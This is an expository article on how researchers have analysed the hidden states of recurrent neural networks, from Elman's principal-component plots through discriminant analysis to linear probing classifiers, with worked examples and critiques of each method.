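# Diagnostic classifiers on recurrent networks: from principal-component plots to linear probing

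## Hidden states, principal components and linear classifiers

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. When the sequence is a sentence, an early word can affect a later output only through the hidden state. For a network that predicts the next word to favour "are" over "is" after "the keys to the old cabinet", its hidden state must depend on "keys" and not only on "cabinet". Training sets the network's weights automatically, and nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in the hidden state, so researchers have to work out afterwards what information a trained network keeps there.

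In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Elman and others plotted hidden states along their principal components, the directions in which the states vary most, and looked for grammatical patterns in the plots. From about 2016, researchers instead trained small classifiers to predict a chosen property, such as whether the subject is singular, from the hidden state alone. A group in Amsterdam called its version diagnostic classification, and the general method is now called probing. The two methods can miss different things, as examples with four points in two dimensions can show.

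### Simple and gated recurrent networks

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced the simple recurrent network, or SRN. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, write its update as

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current word and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state left over from the previous one. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ hold the learned weights, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. (Elman's own units ran from 0 to 1, which changes nothing below.)

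Elman's smallest experiment shows what the term $U h_{t-1}$ contributes. The input was a stream of bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two before it, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The current bit alone does not help predict the next one, so a network without memory could do no better than chance. After 600 passes through a 3,000-bit stream, an SRN with two hidden units made good predictions for every third bit, the only predictable ones. One of its hidden units was highly active when successive bits matched, and the other when they alternated.

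Longer spans are harder. Training works by sending an error signal backwards through the time steps, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explained why the signal tends to die out. Each step back multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. For the logistic function that slope never exceeds 0.25, so along any path through weights smaller than 4 in absolute value the error shrinks exponentially with distance. Their remedy, the LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which changes by addition. In its now standard form the update is

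$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $g_t$ holds candidate values computed from the current word and the previous $h$. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step with their own learned weights. A forget-gate entry near 1 preserves the old value and an entry near 0 erases it. An output gate then scales the squashed cell state to produce $h_t$, the vector that the output layer reads. The 1997 design had no forget gate; Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, recount its later addition, and in their comparison of LSTM variants it turned out to be one of the two most critical components.

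The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, gets by with a single vector:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Each entry of the new state is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, with the weighting set by the update gate $z_t$. The candidate is the SRN update, except that a reset gate first scales down the entries of $h_{t-1}$ so that the candidate can depend on the current word alone. An entry whose update gate stays at 0.99 retains 82% of its original value after twenty words, compared with about a millionth if the gate stays at 0.5.

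An LSTM carries two vectors, $h$ and $c$, from step to step. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes $h$ as a "fast" state, completely rewritten at every step, and $c$ as a "slow" one that holds information for longer. Researchers who inspect an LSTM therefore have to specify which vector they are reading.

### Reading the states with and without labels

Principal-component plots and linear probes need the same preparation. Elman froze the weights of a trained network, ran the words through it once more and saved the 150-number hidden vector at every word. This gives a table with one row for each word in its context and one column for each hidden unit.

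Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only this table. In the standard definition, which Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) set out in *Principal component analysis*, one looks for the unit-length vector $a$ that makes the variance of the data along it, $a^\top S a$, as large as possible, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the columns. The solution satisfies

$$S a = \lambda a$$

so $a$ is an eigenvector of $S$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance in that direction. The next component is the direction of greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the dimensions run out. Dividing one eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives that component's share of the total variance. A plot of the first two components is the flat picture of the data with the least squared error.

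PCA is useful because it can reveal groups that nobody specified in advance. Jolliffe and Cadima's example uses nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. Two components account for over 95% of the variance, and the plot shows a compact cluster and a looser one, probably from different animals, although the analysis had no information about species. But PCA chooses components only by variance, which depends on scale, so multiplying one column of the data by ten changes the components.

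A linear probe needs labels as well as hidden states. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) defined it as a softmax over a weighted sum of the activations, where the softmax turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probe predicts "singular" if $w \cdot h + d > 0$ and "plural" otherwise. Fitting $w$ and $d$ is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers, not recurrent networks, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model.

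Unlike a thermometer, a probe is fitted to the data it measures. A linear classifier with $n$ inputs can fit any labelling of $n + 1$ points in general position, so a probe on 150 hidden units could fit 151 states perfectly even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. Experimenters therefore score a probe on held-out data, examples not used in the fitting, where the accuracy of the coin-toss probe would fall to 50%. A property is *decodable* if a stated kind of probe predicts it from the activations on held-out data.

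### Four states that the first component mixes

Suppose a network has two hidden units and its hidden states form four tight clusters. After a singular subject, the state falls in a cluster centred at (3, 0.5) or (−3, 0.5). After a plural subject, the centre is (3, −0.5) or (−3, −0.5). The first coordinate might reflect something unrelated to grammatical number, such as whether the last word was a noun or a verb.

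The mean is zero, the variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated. The principal components are therefore the two axes, and the first carries 9 / 9.25, or 97.3%, of the variance. That is an excellent one-dimensional summary by the usual standards, but it loses grammatical number completely. One singular and one plural state lie at 3 and another such pair lies at −3, so no rule based on the first component alone can tell singular from plural. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) and threshold zero separates the classes perfectly.

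In two dimensions, plotting the second component recovers exactly the information missing from the first. With hundreds of units, grammatical number might lie on the fortieth component, which few people plot.

Trained networks can compute a feature that barely shows in their leading principal components. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer feedforward network on vectors of 32 binary inputs. It had to output two features at once: the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard. It learned to compute both perfectly on held-out data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around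 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, split by the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only that plot would have concluded that the network did something much simpler than it did.

Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. When the experimenters trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still dominated. The size of a feature in a plot therefore depends partly on the history of training. None of these networks was recurrent, and the 2024 paper notes that some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task can even reverse the bias. The results are a reason for caution about PCA plots in general, but they don't show how much any particular plot of an SRN concealed.

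### Four states that a linear probe cannot sort

XOR also has a geometric form, in which the four states lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and each state's label is the sign of the product of its coordinates. The first two states are positive and the other two are negative.

No linear classifier can separate these points. Classifying the positive states correctly requires $w_1 + w_2 + d > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + d > 0$, which together imply $d > 0$. The negative states require $w_1 - w_2 + d < 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + d < 0$, which together imply $d < 0$, a contradiction. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four points correctly. PCA does no better, because the variance is the same in every direction. The state still fully determines the label, which can be computed by multiplying the two coordinates.

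So a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. Hupkes and colleagues wrote that low accuracy "suggests" that a network does not represent the hypothesised information, and the example shows that a stronger verb would be wrong. This is especially relevant to recurrent networks because at the next time step the network multiplies the state by $U$ and applies tanh again, and a layer of that kind can turn a product into something a linear classifier can read. A linear probe may therefore succeed at one word after failing at the previous one.

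A more powerful probe, such as a classifier with its own hidden layer, would easily separate the four points, but it would do so by computing the XOR itself. Its success would therefore no longer show whether the network had computed it. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger probe may "learn the task". Hupkes and colleagues kept their diagnostic classifiers linear because they wanted a probe to read information out of the hidden state and leave the complex computation to the network.

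The form of the information also matters for a more principled reason. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then the mutual information satisfies $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, so processing can lose information about the source but never add any. The words read so far therefore contain at least as much information about the subject's number as any hidden state computed from them, and by this measure no hidden state is a better representation than the words themselves. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone who had to escape the lion. Linear probes measure whether information is in a form that a linear classifier can use, so information that a probe fails to find may still be present in another form.

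### Decodable, acquired, used

The meaning of a high probe score is open to argument. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) found that researchers had taken good probe performance as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the terms. It helps to distinguish the claims that a property is decodable from the hidden state, that the network acquired it through training, and that the network uses it.

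Held-out accuracy shows whether a property is decodable, but not whether training put it there. Showing that training did requires the same probe to do worse on a network with random weights, the untrained-network baseline. This comparison matters because random networks preserve much of their input. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy before training. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Methods that don't use labels can also find structure that training didn't create. In his 1990 paper, Elman credits Tony Plate with the warning that averaged hidden vectors for words of the same category could cluster together "even without learning", because such words follow similar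 contexts.

A network uses a piece of information if changing or removing that information inside the network changes the output. In the first set of four states, suppose that the output layer reads only the first coordinate and that the recurrent weights $U$ give no weight to the second. A probe for number still scores 100%, but setting the second coordinate to zero changes no current or later prediction. If the output layer reads the second coordinate instead, the same edit leaves it unable to distinguish singular from plural. The probe's score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the output layer.

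Whether a network acquired a feature in training is also separate from whether it uses that feature. In the Lampinen experiments, the easy feature was decodable before training, yet the trained network still had to use it to give the right answer. The 2025 paper therefore treats a pattern of activity as a representation only if it is reliably decodable and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. According to Belinkov, early work on probing largely assumed that the second condition held.

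## The 1990s: reading grammar from plots of hidden states

In 1990, Elman trained an SRN on sentences of two or three words, as well as on the XOR stream. He analyzed its hidden vectors with hierarchical cluster analysis, which builds a tree by joining the closest vectors and then joining the resulting groups. Nouns and verbs fell on separate branches, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate. A word has these properties wherever it appears, but its grammatical role depends on the sentence. For example, "window" is the subject of "the window broke" and the object of "the boy broke the window". Critics of neural networks, notably Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, doubted that a pattern of activations could represent how the parts of a sentence combine.

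Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, addressed that doubt using a language with nested clauses and looked for the nesting in plots of principal components.

### A network trained on relative clauses

The artificial language had 23 items, among them eight nouns, twelve verbs, the pronoun "who" and a full stop. Two of its rules produce the nesting:

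$$NP \to PropN \mid N \mid N\;RC \qquad\qquad RC \to \text{who}\;NP\;VP \mid \text{who}\;VP\,(NP)$$

A noun phrase is a name, a noun, or a noun followed by a relative clause. Since a relative clause can contain another noun phrase, clauses can nest without limit. Verbs agree in number with their subjects. "Chase" and "feed" require an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" cannot.

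The network had 70 hidden units, and its task was to predict the next word. Each word came in as a vector with a single bit switched on, so nothing in the input marked "boys" as a noun, as plural or as related to "boy". After "boys who Mary chases", for example, the next word must be the main verb, and it must be plural to agree with "boys", although "Mary" and "chases" are both singular and more recent. "Chases" normally requires an object, but none can follow it here because "boys" already fills that role.

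In pilot work, the network failed to learn the task when its training included complex sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, with five passes through each set. The first set had no relative clauses, and the share of complex sentences then rose to 25%, 50% and 75%. He tested the trained network on new sentences and compared its outputs with the actual probabilities of each next word in that context. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match. After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys".

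An early word can affect a later prediction only through the hidden state, so this result shows that the state carried the subject's number across the clause. Elman called the success *prima facie* evidence of structured internal representations. He used the plots to examine what form those representations took.

### From cluster trees to trajectories

Elman gave two reasons for moving away from cluster trees. First, a tree shows which states are similar but not where they lie in the space. Second, it does not show how the network moves between states. A state may matter because of where the next word can take the network from it. Elman thought grammatical knowledge lay partly in these dynamics, with a grammatical sentence moving the network along a permitted path, so he wanted to see the path, or trajectory, directly.

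Elman could not plot a path through 70 dimensions directly, and plotting single units would not help if the network spread each distinction over many of them. So he computed the principal components of the hidden vectors that the training set produced, then ran short test sentences through the network and plotted the resulting hidden states along a few of those components.

To study agreement, he used two pairs of sentences. The simple pair was "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys". The longer pair, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", put a relative clause between subject and verb and was new to the network. He plotted the second principal component against word position. In the simple pair, the two lines were slightly apart at the first word and came together once the main verb had appeared. In the longer pair, they stayed apart throughout "who boys chase"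 and converged at the main verb, after which nothing in the grammar depends on the number of the main subject.

Elman plotted components 1 and 3 of the hidden states for "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy". The subject nouns lay in the upper right and the object nouns below them, although the word was "boy" every time. The positions of the three verbs differed according to whether they exclude, allow or require an object. He adds that component 4, which he did not plot, separated nouns from verbs.

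To see how the network represented embedded clauses, Elman plotted its hidden states on principal components 1 and 11. "Boy chases boy" traced a simple shape, with the subject in the lower left, the verb above it and further left, and the object near the upper middle. When he added a relative clause, as in "boy chases boy who chases boy", the clause traced roughly the same shape, shifted to the left and slightly down. A relative clause lay nearer to the subject or the object, depending on which it modified. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the second relative clause repeated the shape with a further shift. Elman interpreted the shift as a systematic code for depth of embedding.

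The network's code for the level of embedding had limited precision and degraded after about three levels. This made predictions less accurate in sentences like "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", where the network has to keep track of the level to match each verb with a subject it read earlier. The effect was smaller when each new clause was attached to the end of the last one, because the level then makes no difference to what can come next.

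### Axes without labels, chosen by eye

PCA uses no grammatical labels, so it cannot fit arbitrary ones as a linear classifier can. Elman would have gotten the same second principal component even if he had been interested in something other than grammatical number.

But Elman used the labels when he chose which components to show. Seventy components give 2,415 possible pairs of axes, and few people would start with components 1 and 11. Elman writes that he found the role of component 2 by examining trajectories along various dimensions, but he doesn't report how many. The number matters because a search through many components will turn up some persistent gaps between sentences whatever the network has learned. In the longer agreement pair, the two sentences have four words before the main verb. If the sign of the gap between them were a coin toss at each word, one component in eight would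 keep the same sign across all four words, or about nine of the seventy. This is only a crude model, since real gaps carry over from word to word. The concern is greater for component 11 than for component 2, which is near the top of the list anyway.

Elman also used few test sentences, and he kept their vocabulary constant so that differences between words would not obscure differences in grammar. As a result, the only nouns in the agreement plots are "boy" and "boys", so a direction that separates these two words would look just like one that separates singular from plural. Setting a threshold on component 2 with "boy" and "boys" and then testing it on "cat" and "cats" would have shown which distinction the component captured.

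The evidence from the embedding plot has a similar gap. In "boy who chases boy chases boy", the main clause resumes after the relative clause, and its verb and object lie where main-clause words normally do, so the leftward shift cannot be a simple count of the words read. However, the only example of a second level of embedding is a sentence in which the deeper clause also comes later. The plot would look the same whether the network encoded depth or only retained a trace of having read "who" twice.

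Elman reported that the embedding pattern held for all sentences with the same grammatical form. He gave no figure for how well any component predicted number or depth, on old sentences or new ones, and he did not compare the trained network with an untrained one. He tested the network's predictions on held-out data, but not his interpretation of the plots. The predictions alone establish that the network carried number across the clause, but the claims about where and how it did so depend on the plots.

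He also noted that PCA is linear, whereas the network may combine the components non-linearly at the next step, so the plots "may give an incomplete picture of the actual computation". Elsewhere he borrowed David Kirsh's argument that whether information counts as explicit depends on the system using it, because one system may easily access a form that another cannot use. By that standard, a distinction that a person can easily see in a plot of components 1 and 11 may not be explicit for the network's output layer.

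### Memory that the task does not need

Elman noticed that in the sentence with two relative clauses, the network used different states for each clause. It could have used the same states for both, since predicting the next word inside the second clause requires no memory of the first. He connected this with a result in *Graded State Machines* by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), who trained SRNs on a language simple enough to show exactly which information is unnecessary.

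The strings came from the Reber grammar, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. A walk from the start node to the end node spells out a string such as TXS or PTVV. Every letter labels two different arrows, so predicting which letters can come next requires knowing the current node, not just the current letter. The path taken to that node adds no further information.

A network with three hidden units learned the grammar perfectly. It accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings, and out of 130,000 random strings it accepted only the 260 that happened to be grammatical. A cluster tree of its hidden states had one main group for each node of the diagram, and within each group the states were sorted by the path that had led to the node. This sorting by path was more prominent in a network with 15 hidden units. Only two nodes still had a single group each, and the states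 for three others were split according to the arrow just followed. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called the match between groups and nodes in the small network "rather the exception than the rule". With only three units, the network lacked the capacity for redundant distinctions, so training removed them.

They describe two opposing pressures on the hidden state. Backpropagation, the training algorithm, pulls together states that call for the same prediction, while every incoming letter changes the state, whether or not the change is useful. Another of their experiments shows how delicate this balance can be. They embedded a shortened Reber grammar between a first and a last letter that had to match, and trained a 15-unit network on 900,000 such strings. It predicted the last letter correctly 75% of the time. Then they made the probabilities inside the embedded part differ slightly depending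 on the first letter, so that remembering that letter helped a little with the predictions in between. A network trained on these strings predicted the last letter correctly 100% of the time, even on test strings without the difference.

Redundant memory makes any plot harder to interpret. If two sets of states lie apart, the network has kept the difference between their histories, but it may have done so only because training didn't remove it. We should expect more of this redundant information in networks with more hidden units. Elman's two relative clauses may be an example.

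### Clusters before training

Given this path information, even the clusters that look useful may owe little to learning. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note that an SRN gives successive identical letters different hidden states "even without any training". Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, tested an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights. Kolen ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through it, and the hidden states formed tight clusters.

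The reason is that recurrent networks tend to shrink differences. Suppose that two copies of a network are in different states $h$ and $h'$ and both receive the same word. For logistic units like Elman's, whose slope never exceeds 1/4,

$$\lVert h_t - h'_t \rVert \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert U \rVert\; \lVert h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $\lVert U \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the recurrent weights can stretch a vector. If that factor is 2, each shared word at least halves the distance, and after five shared words no more than 1/32 of it remains. States that follow the same recent words must therefore lie close together. In the Reber grammar the last two letters determine the node, so clumps that reflect recent letters are automatically clumps that reflect nodes. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery about trained recurrent networks was "a property independent of its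 training", and that learning mostly adjusts how the output layer reads clusters that are already there. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, later confirmed that when the initial weights are small, the clusters in an untrained network correspond to contexts for predicting the next symbol from the most recent ones.

This explanation is plausible for the Reber grammar because the grammar requires so little memory. Passive shrinkage accounts less well for Elman's agreement plot. It predicts that the gap between the "boy" and "boys" sentences should narrow during "who boys chase", where the input is identical, and open again at the main verb, where one sentence has "chases" and the other "chase". In the plot, the gap instead lasted through the shared words and closed at the verb, as one would expect if the network had learned to hold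 number until the verb and then drop it. However, the plot shows only one component out of seventy, and Elman did not test whether any component of an untrained network behaved similarly on the same sentences.

### Kolen's objection to extracted automata

Other researchers went beyond plotting and divided the space of hidden states into regions, then recorded which region led to which under each input symbol. They presented the result as the network's learned finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. In *Fool's Gold*, a paper at the 1993 NIPS machine-learning conference, Kolen argued that the structure of such an automaton may come from how the researcher drew the regions.

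In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input. Two nearby activation vectors may not meet this condition. Kolen constructed a network with three state units and started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps the points lay on both sides of the threshold that decides the output, and by fifty steps they had spread over the whole range of states the network visits. Any region around the starting point, however small, eventually splits. An observer who treats such a region as one state will see unpredictable behavior, although the network is deterministic.

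Kolen's other example uses no network. A point moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer checks at regular intervals whether it is in the right or left half, writing down r or l. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, and within each such "sentence" the two runs differ in length by at most one. The sentences from many points rotating at different speeds together form a language. To recognise it, a machine has to count the r's and compare them with the l's, with no upper limit on the count. A finite automaton cannot do that, and the language belongs to the next class up, the context-free languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same motion produces sentences with three runs of nearly equal length, which form a context-sensitive language and require a more powerful machine to recognise.

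Kolen writes that "the researcher's bias" makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton. The examples do not show that networks trained on language are chaotic, or that any published automaton was wrong. Kolen also allows that someone who wants only the automaton, and will discard the network, need not care how the network worked. The objection applies to people who offer the automaton as a description of the network. They could answer it by showing that states in the same region lead to the same outputs on long new inputs, which is the test the definition implies. A plot of principal components has no comparable test, because its axes alone yield no predictions.

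### Linear analysis with labels

Researchers of the same years also had a linear method that did use labels. Canonical discriminant analysis looks for directions along which labelled classes lie far apart relative to the spread within each class. Let $m$ be the mean of all hidden states, $m_g$ the mean of class $g$ and $n_g$ the number of states in it. The scatter within classes and the scatter between them are

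$$W = \sum_g \sum_{h \in g} (h - m_g)(h - m_g)^\top \qquad\qquad B = \sum_g n_g\,(m_g - m)(m_g - m)^\top$$

and the first canonical direction is the vector $a$ that maximises

$$\frac{a^\top B\, a}{a^\top W a}$$

The same eigenvalue problem yields further directions, up to a total of $G - 1$ for $G$ classes. In the example of four clusters where grammatical number lay on the low-variance axis, the singular and plural means coincide on the first coordinate. The numerator is therefore zero there, and the method picks the second coordinate, which PCA had ranked last. Two classes give a single direction, and adding a threshold makes it a linear classifier. In that sense, the tools for linear probing existed a quarter of a century before the name became common.

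In *Operators and curried functions* (NIPS 1991), Wiles and Bloesch applied the method to an SRN. Each input sequence began with the name of a logical function (AND, OR or XOR), followed by a string of bits. At each bit, the network had to apply the named function to that bit and its own previous output. The smallest automaton for the task has six states, one for each combination of function and last output. Wiles and Bloesch labelled the hidden states with these six classes and plotted them along the canonical directions. The first direction separated the three functions and the third separated outputs of 0 from outputs of 1, so the six classes occupied distinct regions.

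They then drew the transitions between regions. For example, an input of 0 moved the network from the region "AND, last output 1" to "AND, last output 0", but left it where it was if it started in any of the other five. The regions therefore behaved like the states of the automaton, which partly meets the test implied by Kolen's definition. Clustering the hidden states without labels and then applying the discriminant analysis gave similar results, so the labels had not created the groups.

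Two features of the experiment made success likely. The network had only five hidden units, which gave a discriminant little room to fit accidental patterns among hundreds of states. During training, it also had five extra output units, called hints, whose targets specified what the network had to remember at each step. Since output units read the hidden layer through weighted sums, training on the hints pushed the network to keep that information in a linearly readable form. The analysis confirmed that this had worked, but it is weaker evidence about SRNs trained without hints, such as Elman's.

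In *Intersecting regions* (NIPS 1992), Wiles and Ollila studied a feedforward network that had to reproduce descriptions of visual scenes. Each scene had two locations, each either empty or holding an object in one of three shapes and three colours, which makes $(3 \times 3 + 1)^2 = 100$ scenes. When the network had 20 hidden units, discriminant plots separated the scenes by colour or by shape, depending on the labels, and regions such as "contains red" and "contains blue" overlapped exactly where scenes contained both. To the researchers' surprise, the plots also separated scenes by number of objects, which no output unit had to report. With eight hidden units, this separation disappeared. Wiles and Ollila inferred that spare hidden units hold information that the task does not require, much as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found for paths. But a discriminant with 20 inputs is also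 more flexible than one with eight, so some of the difference could come from the analysis rather than the network.

None of this work measured how accurately a discriminant classified unseen states. Wiles and Bloesch found that their network made no errors on new sequences of up to 50 arguments, but they computed the canonical directions from the training data and used them to draw plots. Wiles and Ollila trained their network on all 100 scenes, leaving none for testing.

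### Bullinaria's random groups

*Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) examined a feedforward network that had learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable English words. The network had 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needed, because Bullinaria wanted to study how damage affected it. It pronounced every training word correctly and scored 98.8% on a set of invented words.

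Bullinaria learned little about this network from PCA. The first three components carried 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria explains that two components were enough to separate vowels, consonants and silent letters, but they placed exceptions such as "give" and "pint" among the regular words they resemble, although the network pronounced them correctly. Bullinaria therefore turned to discriminant analysis, with the long *i* of "pint" and the short *i* of "hit" as the two classes.

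Bullinaria measured success by B/S, the share of the total scatter along the chosen direction that lies between the classes. B/S is 1 when each class collapses to a point. With 160 words, B/S was 1.0000, and it was the same when Bullinaria assigned those words to two groups at random, as it had to be with so few points in 300 dimensions. With all 511 relevant cases in the training data, B/S was 0.98 for the real classes and 0.61 for the random ones. But the direction failed to properly classify words and invented words outside the training data, even those the network pronounced correctly. Neither account gives a percentage for this test.

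The method still failed with more data. Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and invented words with the relevant vowel, and the two classes now overlapped heavily along the best direction, with B/S at 0.83. Repeated small adjustments to the direction eventually sorted all of them correctly. But if the direction reflected the network's own distinction, the cases near the dividing line should have been the ones where the network's output was uncertain, and they were not. The same procedure also separated randomly assigned groups.

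The discriminant could be checked against this network's output weights. The output layer computes each sound from a weighted sum of hidden activations, so the difference between the weights for long and short *i* is the direction the network uses to distinguish them. The discriminant lay at 113 degrees to that direction and the adjusted version at 63 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angles were 24 and 3 degrees, and the procedure could no longer separate the random groups. It had separated them in the larger network by using noise from the spare units.

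Bullinaria identified another cause that does not depend on size. Discriminant analysis favors projections in which each class is tightly clustered. Training had led the network to separate the classes but not to reduce the spread within them, because once a weighted sum is far enough out on the flat part of the squashing function, moving it further hardly changes the output.

The 1994 paper concluded that clustering, PCA and discriminant analysis "cannot be reliably used" to view such representations, and recommended looking along the output weights instead. That advice transfers poorly to an SRN. While Elman's network read "who boys chase", it had to hold the number of the main subject for a later verb. The output weights show what affects the current prediction, and information stored for later may lie in directions that don't affect it. For such cases, Bullinaria makes a more useful suggestion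 almost in passing in the longer account, which is to try sorting the same hidden states into random groups and use the result to judge how far to trust the result for the real groups.

A different comparison keeps the real labels but uses an untrained network. *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999) applied discriminant analysis to a network's internal representations of recursive sentences before and after training.

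## 2015 to 2018: trained classifiers alongside plots of single cells

Elman wrote the grammar behind every sentence his 1991 network read, so he knew which states it ought to distinguish. By 2015, researchers were training LSTMs and GRUs with hundreds or thousands of units on novels, source code and encyclopedia articles, which come with no list of such states. The hidden states of a 512-unit network have 130,816 pairs of principal components to plot, over fifty times as many as Elman's. Words in real text also differ in topic, frequency and meaning as well as in grammar, so the directions of greatest variance could reflect any of these differences.

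Some researchers kept plotting, but looked at one cell at a time. From 2016, others trained classifiers on the whole hidden state.

### Cells that track quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel's source code. Their LSTMs had up to three layers of 512 cells. To inspect a cell, they printed a passage and coloured each character by the cell's value at that point.

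Karpathy and colleagues found one cell that started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as indentation deepened. A quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back over at most 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones.

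Lines in the *War and Peace* file break about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted the breaks much better than a statistical model that saw only the previous 20 characters. Some part of the LSTM must therefore have tracked position in the line. The plotted cell is an obvious candidate, but the experimenters did not alter it to see whether the predictions got worse.

The paper gives no count of such readable cells, but in a May 2015 blog post Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interpretable. He called many of the conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is largely distributed. As with Elman's components, people found the cells by inspection and did not score them on new text, although a quote cell that holds its value for 230 characters is unlikely to be a coincidence.

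Together, those cells could hold much information that no plot of a single cell would reveal. Suppose a plural subject raises the activation of each of 100 cells by 0.4 standard deviations, with independent noise. The best threshold on any one cell would classify only 58% of subjects correctly, and the difference would be too small to notice in a coloured passage. A threshold on the sum of all 100 would classify 98% correctly.

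Researchers also continued to plot single cells, with better tools. *LSTMVis* (2016) describes a program in which the user selects a phrase, sees which cells are active throughout it and looks for other passages with the same pattern. The developers tested it on an LSTM trained on nested parentheses. When they selected a phrase at the fourth level of nesting, several cells were active throughout it, and a search for the same pattern found other phrases at that level nearby. The program made the search for cells more systematic, but users still had to judge the matches by eye.

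### What a sentence vector contains

Many systems of the time compressed a sentence into a single vector. Researchers usually compared these vectors by using them in a larger task, such as sentiment classification, which showed which vector worked better but not what it contained. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) wanted a finer comparison in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They cited Elman's and Karpathy's analyses of hidden units but objected that such methods depend on a particular model. A classifier needs only vectors and labels, so researchers can use it to compare a recurrent network with a method without hidden units.

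They compared LSTM auto-encoders, which learn to encode a sentence and then reproduce it, with plain averages of word vectors. Both came in sizes from 100 to 1,000 dimensions. The classifiers had three tasks:

- **Length:** choose one of eight ranges for the number of words. Always choosing the commonest range scores 20%.
- **Word content:** given the sentence vector and a word's vector, decide whether the word occurs in the sentence. Chance is 50%.
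- **Word order:** given the sentence vector and the vectors of two of its words, decide which came first. Chance is again 50%.

The LSTM vectors gave 82% to 87% accuracy on length and up to 91% on order. More surprisingly, the averages gave 45% to 65% on length and 70% on order, although averaging discards both the number of words and their order. At low dimensions, the averages also gave much higher accuracy than the LSTM vectors on word content.

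Adi and colleagues traced the length result to a statistical effect. If word vectors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $k$ dimensions, then the average $s$ of $N$ of them satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s \rVert^2 = \frac{k\sigma^2}{N}$$

so longer sentences have shorter vectors. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, as this explanation predicts.

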